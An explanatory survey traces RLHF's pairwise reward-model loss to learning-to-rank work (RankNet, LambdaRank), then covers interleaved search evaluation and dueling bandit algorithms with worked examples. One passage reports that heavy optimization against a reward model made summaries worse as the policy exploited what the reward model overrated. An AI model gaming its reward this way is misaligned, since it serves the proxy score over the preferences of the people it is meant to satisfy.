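Here *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)). Each part of the formula has a counterpart in RankNet:

| | RankNet | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the two items share | A query | A post, *x* |
| Score of the better item | *a* | *r*(*x*, *y*) |
| Score of the other item | *b* | *r*(*x*, *z*) |
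| Probability of the right order | 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))) | σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *z*)) |
| Label | *T* = 1 for the page with the higher grade | The summary the person chose |
| Loss for one pair | −log *P* | −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *z*)) |

When the label is certain, RankNet and the reward model use the same loss function. If a model scores the preferred summary 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.313 and its slope has a magnitude of 0.269.

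Apart from the formula, the two systems differ considerably. RankNet uses features that describe pages that already exist, and its larger version has about 5,700 weights. OpenAI's reward models take the text itself as input and have up to 6.7 billion parameters in the main experiments. Microsoft's experts graded pages individually, while OpenAI's contractors chose between two summaries. OpenAI released 64,832 of these comparisons, far fewer than RankNet's 3.5 million pairs.

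The largest difference is in how the scores are used after training. A search engine uses only the order of RankNet's scores, so doubling them all would not change the ranking. OpenAI trained a policy to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for diverging from the language model it started as. Doubling every score would halve the penalty's relative weight, so the sizes of the gaps between scores affect the result. The logistic function gives each gap a meaning, as the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer one summary to the other.

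Training against the score also exposes its errors, because a policy can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates, while a ranker can only misplace the pages it is given. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly against an early reward model, people liked the summaries better. With much more optimization, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

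### Why the match does not prove descent

The standard way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model leads to this loss without relying on RankNet. It finds the scores that make people's choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and maximizing that sum is the same as minimizing its negative, which is the sum of −log *P* over all pairs.

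Burges and colleagues, who developed RankNet, credited the logistic function to earlier work on neural networks that estimate probabilities. They cited Bradley and Terry but called the assumption behind that model "overly restrictive" because no set of strengths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. RankNet's probabilities don't reach certainty at any finite gap between scores either, so in practice the difference is slight. Burges and colleagues evidently did not see themselves as applying Bradley and Terry's 1952 model, even though they ended up with its formula.

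OpenAI's citations are better evidence of where the loss came from than the formula is. Stiennon and colleagues credit their approach to reward modeling to learning to rank, though they cite neither RankNet nor Bradley and Terry. They do cite a 2011 book by Liu with the same title as his 2009 survey, which works through RankNet's loss in detail, so the loss could have reached OpenAI through Liu. It could also have come from reinforcement learning. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) points out that OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 work on RLHF already used the Bradley-Terry model.

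Besides Joachims's papers on clicks, Stiennon and colleagues cite two older works that rank search results using explicit feedback. A 1994 paper by Bartell and colleagues combines the results of several retrieval systems. Fuhr's *Optimum polynomial retrieval functions based on the probability ranking principle* (1989) estimates the probability that a document is relevant to a request by minimizing squared errors. It handles one document at a time instead of comparing pairs, so the reward model's loss cannot have come from it. The citation acknowledges the broader idea of learning a scoring function from people's judgments.

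### The search field's case against pairs

By the time OpenAI adopted this loss, search researchers had been criticizing it for more than a decade, mainly because it treats a mistake at the bottom of a list much like one at the top, although users mostly look at the top. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, illustrates the problem with an example whose numbers fit a list with only two relevant pages, at ranks 1 and 15. Thirteen pairs are then in the wrong order. Moving the top page down to rank 4 and the other up to rank 10 reduces that to eleven, but the user loses a good first result, and NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

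Gradient descent can't train directly on NDCG, because NDCG changes only when two pages swap places. A small change in the scores usually leaves it the same, so there is no slope to follow. In 2006, Burges, Ragno and Le got around this with a method called LambdaRank, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. Training uses only the slopes of the loss, so they chose the slopes directly. They tried ten rules for doing this and kept the one that worked best on web-search data. It multiplies RankNet's slope for each pair of pages by the change in NDCG from swapping them. When a relevant page is directly below an irrelevant one, the resulting slope is about 60 times as large at ranks 1 and 2 as at ranks 14 and 15, given the same gap in scores.

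LambdaRank clearly beat RankNet on a large artificial dataset and also improved web-search rankings. On a company's internal search engine, with only 400 queries, the difference was not statistically significant. A later version, LambdaMART, replaced the neural network with a combination of decision trees, and a group of LambdaMART rankers helped Microsoft win Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition. LambdaMART is still in use and is the basis of the default ranking objective in version 3.0 of XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning library.

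Other criticisms concern the pairs themselves. Ten pages spread evenly over five grades make 40 pairs with different grades, and a hundred make 4,000, so a few queries with many graded pages can dominate training. Liu reports that dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs improved rankings significantly. He also notes that pairs sharing a page are not independent, although standard classification methods assume independent examples. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) argued in *Learning to Rank* that the unit of training should be the whole list. Their listwise loss, based on the probability of an ordering, outperformed pairwise methods in their experiments.

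LambdaRank's weights have no direct use in reward modeling, because a chatbot's user sees one answer instead of a ranked page. A listwise loss would fit more easily. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is the data a listwise loss requires. It then split every ranking into pairs, up to 36 per prompt, and used the pairwise loss. It also divided each prompt's loss by the number of pairs, the same remedy Liu describes. OpenAI's stated reasons were practical. Shuffling pairs from different prompts together had made the reward model overfit, and keeping each prompt's pairs together meant processing each answer only once. Anyone training on rankings could run into the same problems, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

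Zhu and colleagues compared splitting rankings into pairs with using each ranking whole. For whole rankings they used the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 for the first choice times 0.731 for the second, or 0.486. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods approach the right scores as data accumulate, but that using the full ranking eventually gives more precise estimates. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is simpler than a real reward model, and it does not establish an advantage for small datasets. In 2023, they still described splitting into pairs as the current method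 for language models.

Zhu and colleagues also found a version of the search field's main objection that does apply to RLHF. A reward model can fit the comparisons well on average and still overrate an answer that rarely appeared in them, and a policy that always picks the highest score will then choose that answer. They constructed a problem with four possible answers in which such a policy keeps a substantial expected loss no matter how many comparisons it learns from. Lowering the scores of answers with little data behind them solves the problem. In their view, OpenAI's penalty for straying from the original language model works similarly, by keeping the policy close to the kinds of answers people have compared.

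## Interleaving and a search engine that tunes itself

The ranking SVM and RankNet learn from comparisons between individual pages. Search engineers also have to compare whole rankers, such as when deciding whether a newly trained one should replace the one in use. They usually run an A/B test, in which half the users get ranker A's results, half get ranker B's, and the engineers compare a measure such as clicks per query. Interleaving instead gives every user a mixture of both rankers' results. Joachims used an early form of it to test Striver in 2002. In 2009, he and Yisong Yue developed an algorithm that uses such comparisons between rankers to improve a ranker while people are using it.

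### Merging two rankings into one page

The best-known version, team-draft interleaving, works like two captains picking teams for a playground game. In each round, the search engine flips a coin to decide which ranker goes first. It adds that ranker's highest result that isn't on the page yet, does the same for the other ranker, and records which ranker supplied each result. Suppose two rankers give these results for "jaguar speed":

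| Rank | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Jaguar car dealership | An encyclopedia entry on the jaguar |
| 2 | Top speeds of Jaguar sports cars | A list of the fastest land animals |
| 3 | An encyclopedia entry on the jaguar | Top speeds of Jaguar sports cars |
| 4 | A list of the fastest land animals | A video of a jaguar running |
| 5 | The Jacksonville Jaguars football team | A Jaguar car dealership |

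In round one, the coin favors A, so the page starts with the dealership from A and the encyclopedia entry from B. In round two, the coin favors B, which adds the list of land animals from B and the sports cars from A. In round three, A goes first again. Its third and fourth results are already on the page, so the engine adds the football team. B's third result is there too, so the engine adds the video. The user sees one ordinary list:

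| Place on the page | Result | Click counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Jaguar car dealership | A |
| 2 | An encyclopedia entry on the jaguar | B |
| 3 | A list of the fastest land animals | B |
| 4 | Top speeds of Jaguar sports cars | A |
| 5 | The Jacksonville Jaguars football team | A |
| 6 | A video of a jaguar running | B |

Someone who clicks the encyclopedia entry and the list of land animals gives B a 2–0 win. Someone who clicks only the sports cars gives A a 1–0 win, and one click on each side is a tie. The engineers count how many searches each ranker won. If B wins 550 of 1,000 searches that weren't ties, the result is about three standard deviations from an even split, so it is unlikely to be luck.

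The coin flips make each ranker equally likely to supply the top result, so position bias helps neither. They also keep random clicks from favoring either ranker. Joachims's 2002 rule, now called balanced interleaving, can favor one ranker even when clicks are random, because it gives credit according to how high each ranker placed the clicked page. Suppose A ranks four pages W, X, Y, Z and B ranks them X, Y, Z, W. B places X, Y and Z higher than A does, so a click on a random page favors B three times out of four.

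Team-draft interleaving can also fail, by missing a real difference between two rankers. Suppose ranker A orders three results W, X, Y, ranker B orders them X, Y, W, and only Y is useful. B is better because it puts Y second instead of third. But W and X always fill the first round, and Y then goes to whichever ranker wins the next coin flip. Each ranker gets credit for Y half the time, so the test shows no difference.

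### Damaged rankers on a scientific archive

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims introduced the team-draft method in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008) and tested it on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They deliberately made the engine worse so that they would know which ranker should win each comparison. In one series, they compared the original ranker with a simplified one, which gave no special treatment to fields such as the title, and with a third that also shuffled the top results. In the other, they compared the original with versions that swapped two or four of its top five results with lower ones. Each series had three rankers and therefore three pairs, giving six comparisons in total.

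Some users saw results from a single ranker, as in an A/B test, and others saw results interleaved from two rankers. For the single rankers, the researchers calculated eight absolute measures, including clicks per query, how often users clicked nothing, and how often they rephrased the query. None of the eight ordered the rankers reliably. Both balanced and team-draft interleaving put the better ranker ahead in all six comparisons, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

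The software engineer Greg Linden called this result surprising in a blog post, *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008). He repeated the paper's explanation that an interleaved page gives searchers an easier task, since they only have to prefer one result to another. Carterette and colleagues made much the same argument for asking assessors to choose between documents instead of grading each one.

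Absolute measures are also hard to interpret. Users might click less because the results are bad or because the first one answered the question. People also differ far more in how much they click than rankers differ in quality. Yue's slides, *The Dueling Bandits Problem*, illustrate this second problem with an imaginary taste test of Pepsi and another soft drink. When three people get one drink and three get the other, the totals are 8 cans and 9, but one very thirsty person drank 5 of the 9. When all six can have both drinks, all of them drink more Pepsi. Each person's thirst then affects both totals, so it no longer hides the preference.

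The arXiv experiment had two limits. Its search engine had far less traffic than a commercial one, and Radlinski and colleagues said only that the absolute measures failed at their sample size. Most of the changes they tested were also crude degradations of the ranking, while engineers at a large company usually want to detect small improvements.

*Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) addressed both problems with data from two major commercial search engines. In one of its charts, which Yue reproduces, interleaving needed about a hundredth as many queries as an A/B test to tell which of two Yahoo ranking functions was better, whether the A/B test used clicks on the top result or total clicks. According to an update to Linden's post, Radlinski found in 2010 that detecting a small change in relevance took only about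 ten times as many clicks as explicit judgments from paid judges, and clicks cost almost nothing.

Amazon has since reported a similar advantage in product search. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* describes ten live experiments in which a corrected form of balanced interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests, and *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* reports as many as 75 experiments. The ratio depends on the rankers and the A/B measure, but interleaving was more sensitive on all three kinds of search engine. A win by interleaving doesn't show how much a change is worth in sales or clicks, and Zhao and colleagues met the same lack of scale with paintings. Amazon's researchers partly addressed this by showing that their interleaving scores correlate strongly with the corresponding A/B measurements.

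### A ranker that learns from duels

Interleaving shows which of two finished rankers is better, but someone still has to build them. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, automated that part as well. Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, keeps one current ranker and tests altered copies against it on live queries. The ranker is a list of weights, as in the ranking SVM. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

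1. It chooses a random direction in which to change the weights.
2. It makes a candidate ranker by moving the current weights a distance δ in that direction.
3. It interleaves the results of the two rankers and sees which one wins the clicks.
4. If the candidate wins, it moves the current weights a distance γ in the same direction. If not, it leaves them where they are.

Suppose the current ranker has a weight of 0.60 for how well the title matches the query and 0.40 for the number of links to the page. The random direction is +0.8 for the title and −0.6 for links. With δ = 0.5, the candidate's weights are 1.00 and 0.10. If the candidate wins and γ = 0.05, the new weights are 0.64 and 0.37. The test step δ is larger than the update step γ because nearly identical rankers would produce nearly identical pages, and users could not tell them apart. The small update limits the harm when a bad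 candidate wins by chance.

Any single duel is close to a coin toss, but the errors largely cancel. Say that a change in one direction gives the candidate a 55% chance of winning, and the opposite change a 45% chance. The algorithm is equally likely to try either. If it tries each of them 100 times, it moves forward about 55 times and back about 45 times, for a net gain of ten small steps. Averaged over all directions, the expected step is:

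γ × (δ / *d*) × (the gradient of the candidate's chance of winning)

Here *d* is the number of weights, and the gradient is the direction in which that chance rises fastest, after some smoothing over nearby rankers. So the algorithm moves toward better rankers without calculating the gradient. Dividing by *d* reflects how inefficient guessing is, since a random change to hundreds of weights usually has little in common with the best one. Yue and Joachims adapted this approach from Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, who showed in 2005 how to follow a gradient when each trial gives only one number. In the dueling version, a win or a loss replaces that number.

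### The regret bound

Yue and Joachims defined regret by comparing both rankers in each duel with the best possible one. If *w*\* is the best ranker, and *w* and *w*′ are the two in the duel, one query adds:

[P(*w*\* beats *w*) − ½] + [P(*w*\* beats *w*′) − ½]

If 60% of users would prefer the best ranker to the current one, and 55% would prefer it to the candidate, the query adds 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 to the regret. Interleaving the best ranker with itself adds nothing.

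To bound the total, they assumed that every ranker has a hidden value that governs its duels as in the Bradley-Terry model, though they also allowed other curves shaped like the logistic function. The value has to be strictly concave in the weights, like a hill with one summit and no ledges, so that going uphill from anywhere leads to the best ranker. Small changes to the weights may make only small changes to the chance of winning. Duels have to be independent of each other, and the allowed weights have to form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Under these assumptions, the expected regret after *T* queries is at most:

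2 *λ* *T*^(3/4) √(26 *R* *d* *L*)

*R* is the radius of a ball that contains the allowed weights, *L* limits how quickly the chance of winning can change as the weights change, and *λ* is a factor that approaches 1 as *T* grows. Because total regret is bounded in proportion to *T*^(3/4), the bound on average regret per query shrinks in proportion to 1 / *T*^(1/4). Halving that bound takes 16 times as many queries, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. A learner can achieve much lower regret when it has only a short list of options to choose from.

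The bound is also very loose. With the 367 weights used in Yue and Joachims's search experiment, and with *R* and *L* both set to 1 for illustration, it stays above the worst possible regret until about 1.5 billion queries. It guarantees that learning eventually works, but it isn't useful for estimating how long a real search engine would take.

A decade later, *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) showed that the guarantee does not cover linear rankers, which researchers had been using the algorithm to train. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so no single set of weights is best. Scaling also breaks the smoothness assumption. If one ranker is better than another, shrinking both sets of weights toward zero brings them arbitrarily close together, but the rankings, and so the difference in quality, stay the same. Yue and Joachims avoided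 the scaling problem in their search experiment by fixing the overall length of the weight vector, but the allowed weights then form the surface of a sphere, which is not convex.

### Ten million simulated queries

Yue and Joachims tested the algorithm only in simulations. They began with five artificial value functions of 50 weights each, where the best point was known and a random point had an average regret of about 1. With the best step size for each function, the algorithm's average regret ranged from 0.30 to 0.76. They also compared it with two versions of Flaxman and colleagues' method, which received the exact probability of winning instead of a single outcome. The dueling algorithm performed about as well overall and beat one of the two versions on three of the five functions.

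The more realistic test used Microsoft web-search data supplied by Chris Burges of RankNet. The data had 1,000 training queries with about 50 pages each, and human grades for every page. For each query, a simulated user compared the two rankings by NDCG over the top ten results and preferred the better one with a probability given by the logistic function of ten times the difference in NDCG. The better ranking therefore won 73% of the time with a lead of 0.1, but only 52.5% of the time with a lead of 0.01.

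After ten million comparisons, the ranker reached an NDCG of 0.596, against 0.612 for a ranking SVM trained on the same data. Updating the weights after every hundred queries worked about as well as updating them after every query, which matters because a company might update its ranker only once a day. With the best settings for updates every hundred queries, NDCG averaged 0.584 over the whole run and finished at 0.595, so users would have spent little time with bad results while the ranker was learning.

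The small gap to the ranking SVM is impressive because the SVM could use the grade of each page, while the dueling algorithm learned only which of two whole rankings won. But the dueling algorithm needed far more data. Each training query came up about 10,000 times on average, and a site with 1,000 searches a day would take 27 years to collect ten million comparisons. The simulation broke several of the theory's assumptions, since NDCG jumps when pages swap places and has more than one peak. The results therefore suggest that the method works in more cases than the proof covers. However, the simulation assumed that all users value the same thing, which isn't true of real users.

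The algorithm became the starting point for almost all research on rankers that learn from live users. According to Oosterhuis and de Rijke, ten years of extensions sped up early learning but brought no measurable long-term improvement. They compared the algorithm with their own newer method, which returns to comparing individual pages. That method shows users partly random rankings, uses a rule close to Joachims's from 2002 to infer which pages they preferred, and changes the weights to favor those pages. Each simulation ran for a million searches, with users who clicked either perfectly or almost at random. The table gives NDCG over the top ten results on three public datasets, for the near-random users who read from the top down.

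| Dataset | Users | Dueling bandit gradient descent | Page comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Perfect | 0.730 | 0.752 |
| Yahoo | Near-random | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Microsoft | Perfect | 0.426 | 0.442 |
| Microsoft | Near-random | 0.320 | 0.420 |
| Istella | Perfect | 0.554 | 0.592 |
| Istella | Near-random | 0.415 | 0.563 |

The dueling method did worse in every case, and the gap was widest when clicks were noisy. Better interleaving would not have closed the gap, because even when Oosterhuis and de Rijke replaced the clicks with a perfect judge of which ranker was better for each query, the dueling method still did worse than the page-comparison method did with perfect users. They had no theoretical explanation, but one plausible reason is that a duel reduces everything a user did on the results page to a single win or loss, which discards the evidence about which pages the user liked.

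### A policy without a reward model

In reinforcement learning terms, the ranker is a policy, and Yue and Joachims improved it directly from people's comparisons. Their algorithm never estimates the hidden value of each ranker, which appears only in their proof. RLHF developers, by contrast, train a reward model to estimate such a value.

OpenAI and DeepMind chose the reward model from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing systems by having people compare pairs of short video clips. They wrote that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. After learning from a few comparisons, a reward model can score any amount of new behavior, whereas dueling bandit gradient descent uses each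 comparison for one small step, then discards it. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task for the simulated robots. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour, while the ten million in Yue and Joachims's search simulation would have taken about 11,000 hours.

The two tasks are too different for these counts to show which method learns faster, but the counts do show why a method that suits a search engine would not suit a laboratory. A search engine gets comparisons for free from its users' searches, while a laboratory has to pay for each one. That cost alone would have ruled this algorithm out, so the laboratories' different design is poor evidence that they didn't know about dueling bandits. People were also comparing different things, since an interleaved page sets two rankers against each other, while Christiano and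 colleagues' clips showed the behavior of a single policy as it learned.

The direct approach eventually reached RLHF research, as one of the ways to train without a reward model. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, perturb a policy and have people compare the perturbed version's behavior with the original's. They cite Yue and Joachims, and they concede that the number of human comparisons needed may limit the method's practical use.

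## The K-armed dueling bandit problem

Dueling bandit gradient descent searches an unlimited range of ranking functions, which is one reason it learns so slowly, but a short list of functions is often enough. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2012) gives the example of a company that installs a search engine for a new customer's internal documents. The engine comes with K ready-made ranking functions, and employees can show which one suits their documents by clicking on interleaved results. The engine has to find that function while showing employees as few poor results as possible.

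### Two picks per step

The learner has K options, which researchers call arms. Each pair of options has a fixed winning chance that the learner doesn't know. At each step, the learner picks two options, or the same option twice, and sees only which one won. The outcomes are independent of each other. Yue and colleagues write each chance as one half plus a gap, ε:

P(*i* beats *j*) = ½ + ε(*i*, *j*)

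If *b* is the best option, a duel between *i* and *j* adds one of these amounts to the regret:

- Strong regret: ε(*b*, *i*) + ε(*b*, *j*)
- Weak regret: the smaller of ε(*b*, *i*) and ε(*b*, *j*)

Strong regret is the same measure as for dueling bandit gradient descent, while weak regret counts only the gap between the best option and the better of the two being compared. Suppose A is the best of three ranking functions and beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time. A's win rates exceed 50% by 0.10 and 0.20, and these are the gaps for B and C.

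| Duel | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | 0 |
| A against C | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | 0 |
| B against B | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B against C | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.10 |

The regret from comparing B with C depends only on how much users would have preferred A to each of them, not on which of the two wins or how often B beats C. If each user got B or C at random, 65% would have preferred A. That is 15 percentage points more than half, and strong regret is twice that, or 0.30.

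Papers define regret differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Many later papers halve the strong regret, which gives 0.15 for B against C. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define strong regret as the larger of the two gaps, which gives 0.20. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) mainly uses a binary version, in which weak regret is 1 for a step if the best option is missing from the pair, strong regret is 1 if the best option doesn't fill both places, and each is 0 otherwise.

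A search engine that commits to A shows only A's results, which amounts to comparing A with itself. This comparison incurs no regret under any of these definitions, but it gives the learner no information, because the outcome is a fair coin toss. In an ordinary bandit problem, using the best option at least improves the estimate of its reward. Under strong regret, a dueling learner has to choose between exploration and exploitation at every step. Weak regret removes much of this tension, because comparing A with B incurs no regret and still provides information.

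### What the assumptions forbid

Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a true order and that the better of any two wins more than half of their duels, which rules out cycles. They make two further assumptions about the sizes of the gaps. For any three options where *i* is better than *j* and *j* is better than *k*:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: ε(*i*, *k*) is at least as large as both ε(*i*, *j*) and ε(*j*, *k*)
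- Stochastic triangle inequality: ε(*i*, *k*) is at most ε(*i*, *j*) + ε(*j*, *k*)

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time. Under strong transitivity, A must beat C at least 65% of the time, so A does no worse against C than against the stronger B. Under the triangle inequality, A can beat C at most 75% of the time, so two small advantages cannot add up to a very large one. For example, if A beats B and B beats C only 51% of the time, A cannot beat C 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both assumptions but is much stricter, since it would fix A's chance against C at 74% in the first example.

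Under strong transitivity, the best option's smallest gap is with the second-best, which is therefore the hardest to tell apart from it. The triangle inequality limits how much the second option in a duel can add to the regret, which lets Yue and colleagues prove the same bound for strong regret as for weak regret, up to a constant.

### Interleaved Filter

The algorithm that Yue and colleagues propose, Interleaved Filter, first looks for the best option and then plays it against itself for the rest of the time. It needs to know in advance how many steps, *T*, there will be. The search works as follows:

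1. Pick a random option as the candidate.
2. Let the candidate duel each remaining option in turn, over and over, and record its share of wins against each.
3. Drop any option that the candidate has clearly beaten.
4. When an option has clearly beaten the candidate, drop the candidate and put the winner in its place. Also drop every option that the old candidate was ahead of, even if the lead was not yet clear. Then start counting again from zero.
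5. Stop when only the candidate is left.

One option's lead over another is clear when its share of wins differs from one half by more than √(log(*TK*²) / *n*), where *n* is the number of duels between them. With *K* = 3 options and *T* = 1,000,000 queries, this margin is 40 percentage points after 100 duels and 10 points after 1,600.

Suppose the search starts with B as the candidate, and B beats C 65% of the time. If the observed win rates stay close to the true probabilities, B eliminates C after about 710 duels, and A eliminates B after about 1,600. The duels with C add 710 × 0.30 = 213 to the strong regret, and those with A add 1,600 × 0.10 = 160. The remaining queries, roughly 997,700, show only A and add no regret, so the total is about 370. Picking both options at random for all million queries would have given a regret of about 200,000.

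The expected regret of Interleaved Filter grows in proportion to:

*K* × log *T* / (the gap between the best two options)

Telling two options apart takes a number of duels proportional to 1 / gap². If the gap halves, the match between them takes four times as many duels, but each duel adds half as much regret, so the regret from the match doubles. This is why the formula contains the factor 1 / gap.

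The logarithm comes from guarding against a wrong final choice. Committing to the wrong option could add regret on every remaining query, so the algorithm keeps the chance of doing so below 1 in *T*. Each tenfold reduction in the allowed chance of error lengthens a match by the same amount. Going from a million queries to a billion therefore raises log *T* by 50%. The bound for dueling bandit gradient descent, which grows as *T*^(3/4), would rise about 178-fold, though that algorithm is measured against a much larger set of rankers.

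The factor *K* depends on the extra eliminations in step 4. Each new candidate is better than the old one and, at worst, equally likely to be any of the better options, so the search moves up the ranking quickly. A thousand options need only eight or nine candidates on average. Without the extra eliminations, each candidate might have to face nearly all the others, and the bound would be *K* log *K*. With them, an option worse than the candidate has at least an even chance of being eliminated each time the candidate changes, so it plays at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 matches against better candidates on average. Dropping these options is safe because of strong transitivity. If A has clearly beaten B, and C was behind B, C is very unlikely to be better than A.

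Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general. They considered problems where the better option always wins by the same gap. To rule out an option as the best, an algorithm has to try it a number of times proportional to log *T* / gap², and each trial adds at least the gap to the regret. With *K* − 1 options to rule out, the total regret matches the bound for Interleaved Filter up to a constant factor.

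### Beat the Mean

Real preferences broke the assumptions almost at once. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, reported interleaving results for six ranking functions on arXiv's search engine. Function A beat B 55% of the time and B beat D 56% of the time, so strong transitivity requires A to beat D at least 56% of the time. It won only 54%. Yue and Joachims therefore allowed violations up to a factor γ:

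γ × ε(best, *k*) is at least as large as both ε(best, *j*) and ε(*j*, *k*)

Setting γ to 1 gives strong transitivity for comparisons involving the best option, but the arXiv results require a γ of 1.5. Yue and Joachims kept the triangle inequality and wrote that the arXiv results satisfied it, but the figures in their table violate it. A beat C 55% of the time and C beat E 51% of the time, so A should have beaten E at most 56% of the time, but it won 61%. The discrepancy does not undermine the method, because these are estimates with some sampling error and Yue and Joachims note that their proofs extend to a looser triangle inequality. Still, neither original assumption matched the first real data in this line of work.

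Their algorithm, Beat the Mean, compares each option with the average of the field instead of with a candidate. It repeatedly takes the option with the fewest recorded duels, plays it against a random remaining option, and records whether it won. An option's score is its share of wins. When the lowest score is clearly below the highest, the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring option and deletes the duels against it from the others' records.

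Beat the Mean avoids a weakness of Interleaved Filter, whose regret depends heavily on the first candidate. When transitivity fails, each candidate may lose first to the option just above it, so the search can pass through nearly all *K* options one by one. In simulations with up to 500 options and γ = 1.3, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than the number of options, while Beat the Mean's grew roughly in proportion to that number. Even with γ = 1, Interleaved Filter's results varied far more from run to run than Beat the Mean's.

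The guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows, because the bound is the earlier one multiplied by γ⁷. For γ = 1.5, that factor is 17. Yue and Joachims expected γ to be close to 1 in practice, but a 2013 preprint by Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, found values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 in sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers. The factors for the smallest and largest sets are about 63,000 and 530 billion. The user also has to choose γ before the algorithm starts. Too high a value slows learning, and with too low a value the algorithm may settle on an option that wins by large margins against weak opponents but loses to the best one.

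### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, published by Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues in 2014, removed most of these requirements. Its algorithm, RUCB, needs neither γ nor the number of steps and assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The remaining options need not have a consistent order. To see how much this helps, the researchers took 64 simple rankers from a public web-search dataset and checked subsets of every size. More than 97% of the subsets had a Condorcet winner, while the share with a complete order fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

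RUCB adapts a standard method for ordinary bandits called upper confidence bound (UCB), which judges each option by the highest value that the data still make plausible. For a pair of options, this is the share of wins plus √(α log *t* / *n*), where *t* is the current step, *n* is the number of duels between the two, and α is a constant. At each step, the algorithm:

1. Finds every option that could still plausibly beat or tie with all the others, and picks one of these as the champion.
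2. Picks the challenger with the highest plausible chance of beating the champion. The champion's chance against itself counts as exactly one half.
3. Lets them duel and records the result.

Suppose A has beaten B in 60 of 100 duels by step 1,000, and α is 0.51. B's share of wins is 0.40 and its bonus is 0.19, so its highest plausible chance of beating A is 0.59, and it may still be worth testing. If A has won 600 of 1,000 duels by step 10,000, B's bonus is only 0.07 and its highest plausible chance is 0.47. Once every challenger's highest plausible chance is below one half, the champion duels itself, which adds no regret. But the bonus grows slowly with *t*, so B eventually gets another test, in this case around step 330 million. Because the algorithm keeps retesting challengers this way, it doesn't need the number of steps to be fixed in advance.

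Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's regret grows only as *K* log *T*, even though a table of *K* options has about *K*²/2 separate winning chances. Once the pool of possible champions has shrunk to a single option, RUCB stores that option and picks it as champion at least half the time, as long as the data don't rule it out. After that, most duels involve the best option, and few compare the weaker ones with each other. The bound also depends on the sizes of the gaps. They point out that Interleaved Filter has the better bound when most options are close to the best and a few are much worse, provided its stronger assumptions hold.

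Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB in simulations with 16, 32 and 64 of the rankers, 100 times for each set, with 4.5 million steps per run. Its average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, a 2013 method that also assumes only a Condorcet winner, and even RUCB's worst run had less regret than SAVAGE's best. Beat the Mean's regret was still rising in a straight line at the end, so its regret per step had not begun to fall. These results support RUCB better than its theoretical bound does. The bound includes a constant that doesn't grow with *T* but can be enormous. With the experiments' α of 0.51, 16 rankers and a 5% chance of failure, it has more than 280 digits. A larger α makes the constant manageable but also makes the algorithm explore more.

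### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replaced much of this optimism with random sampling. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, draws a random value from each distribution, and acts as if those values were correct. It still tries options that are probably bad, but less and less often. If B has beaten A in 40 of 100 duels, the value drawn for B's chance of beating A will be above one half about 2% of the time.

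For duels, Wu and Liu make two separate sets of draws. They pick the option that beats the most others in the first set, then pick as its opponent the option with the best chance against it in the second. Drawing twice lets the same option be picked both times, so the algorithm can play the best option against itself without getting stuck on a poor one.

They still use confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to be the best. In their example, option A beats each other option only 50.1% of the time, while option B loses narrowly to A but always beats all the others. B would usually have the most wins in random draws, so without the exclusions the algorithm could keep picking B for a long time.

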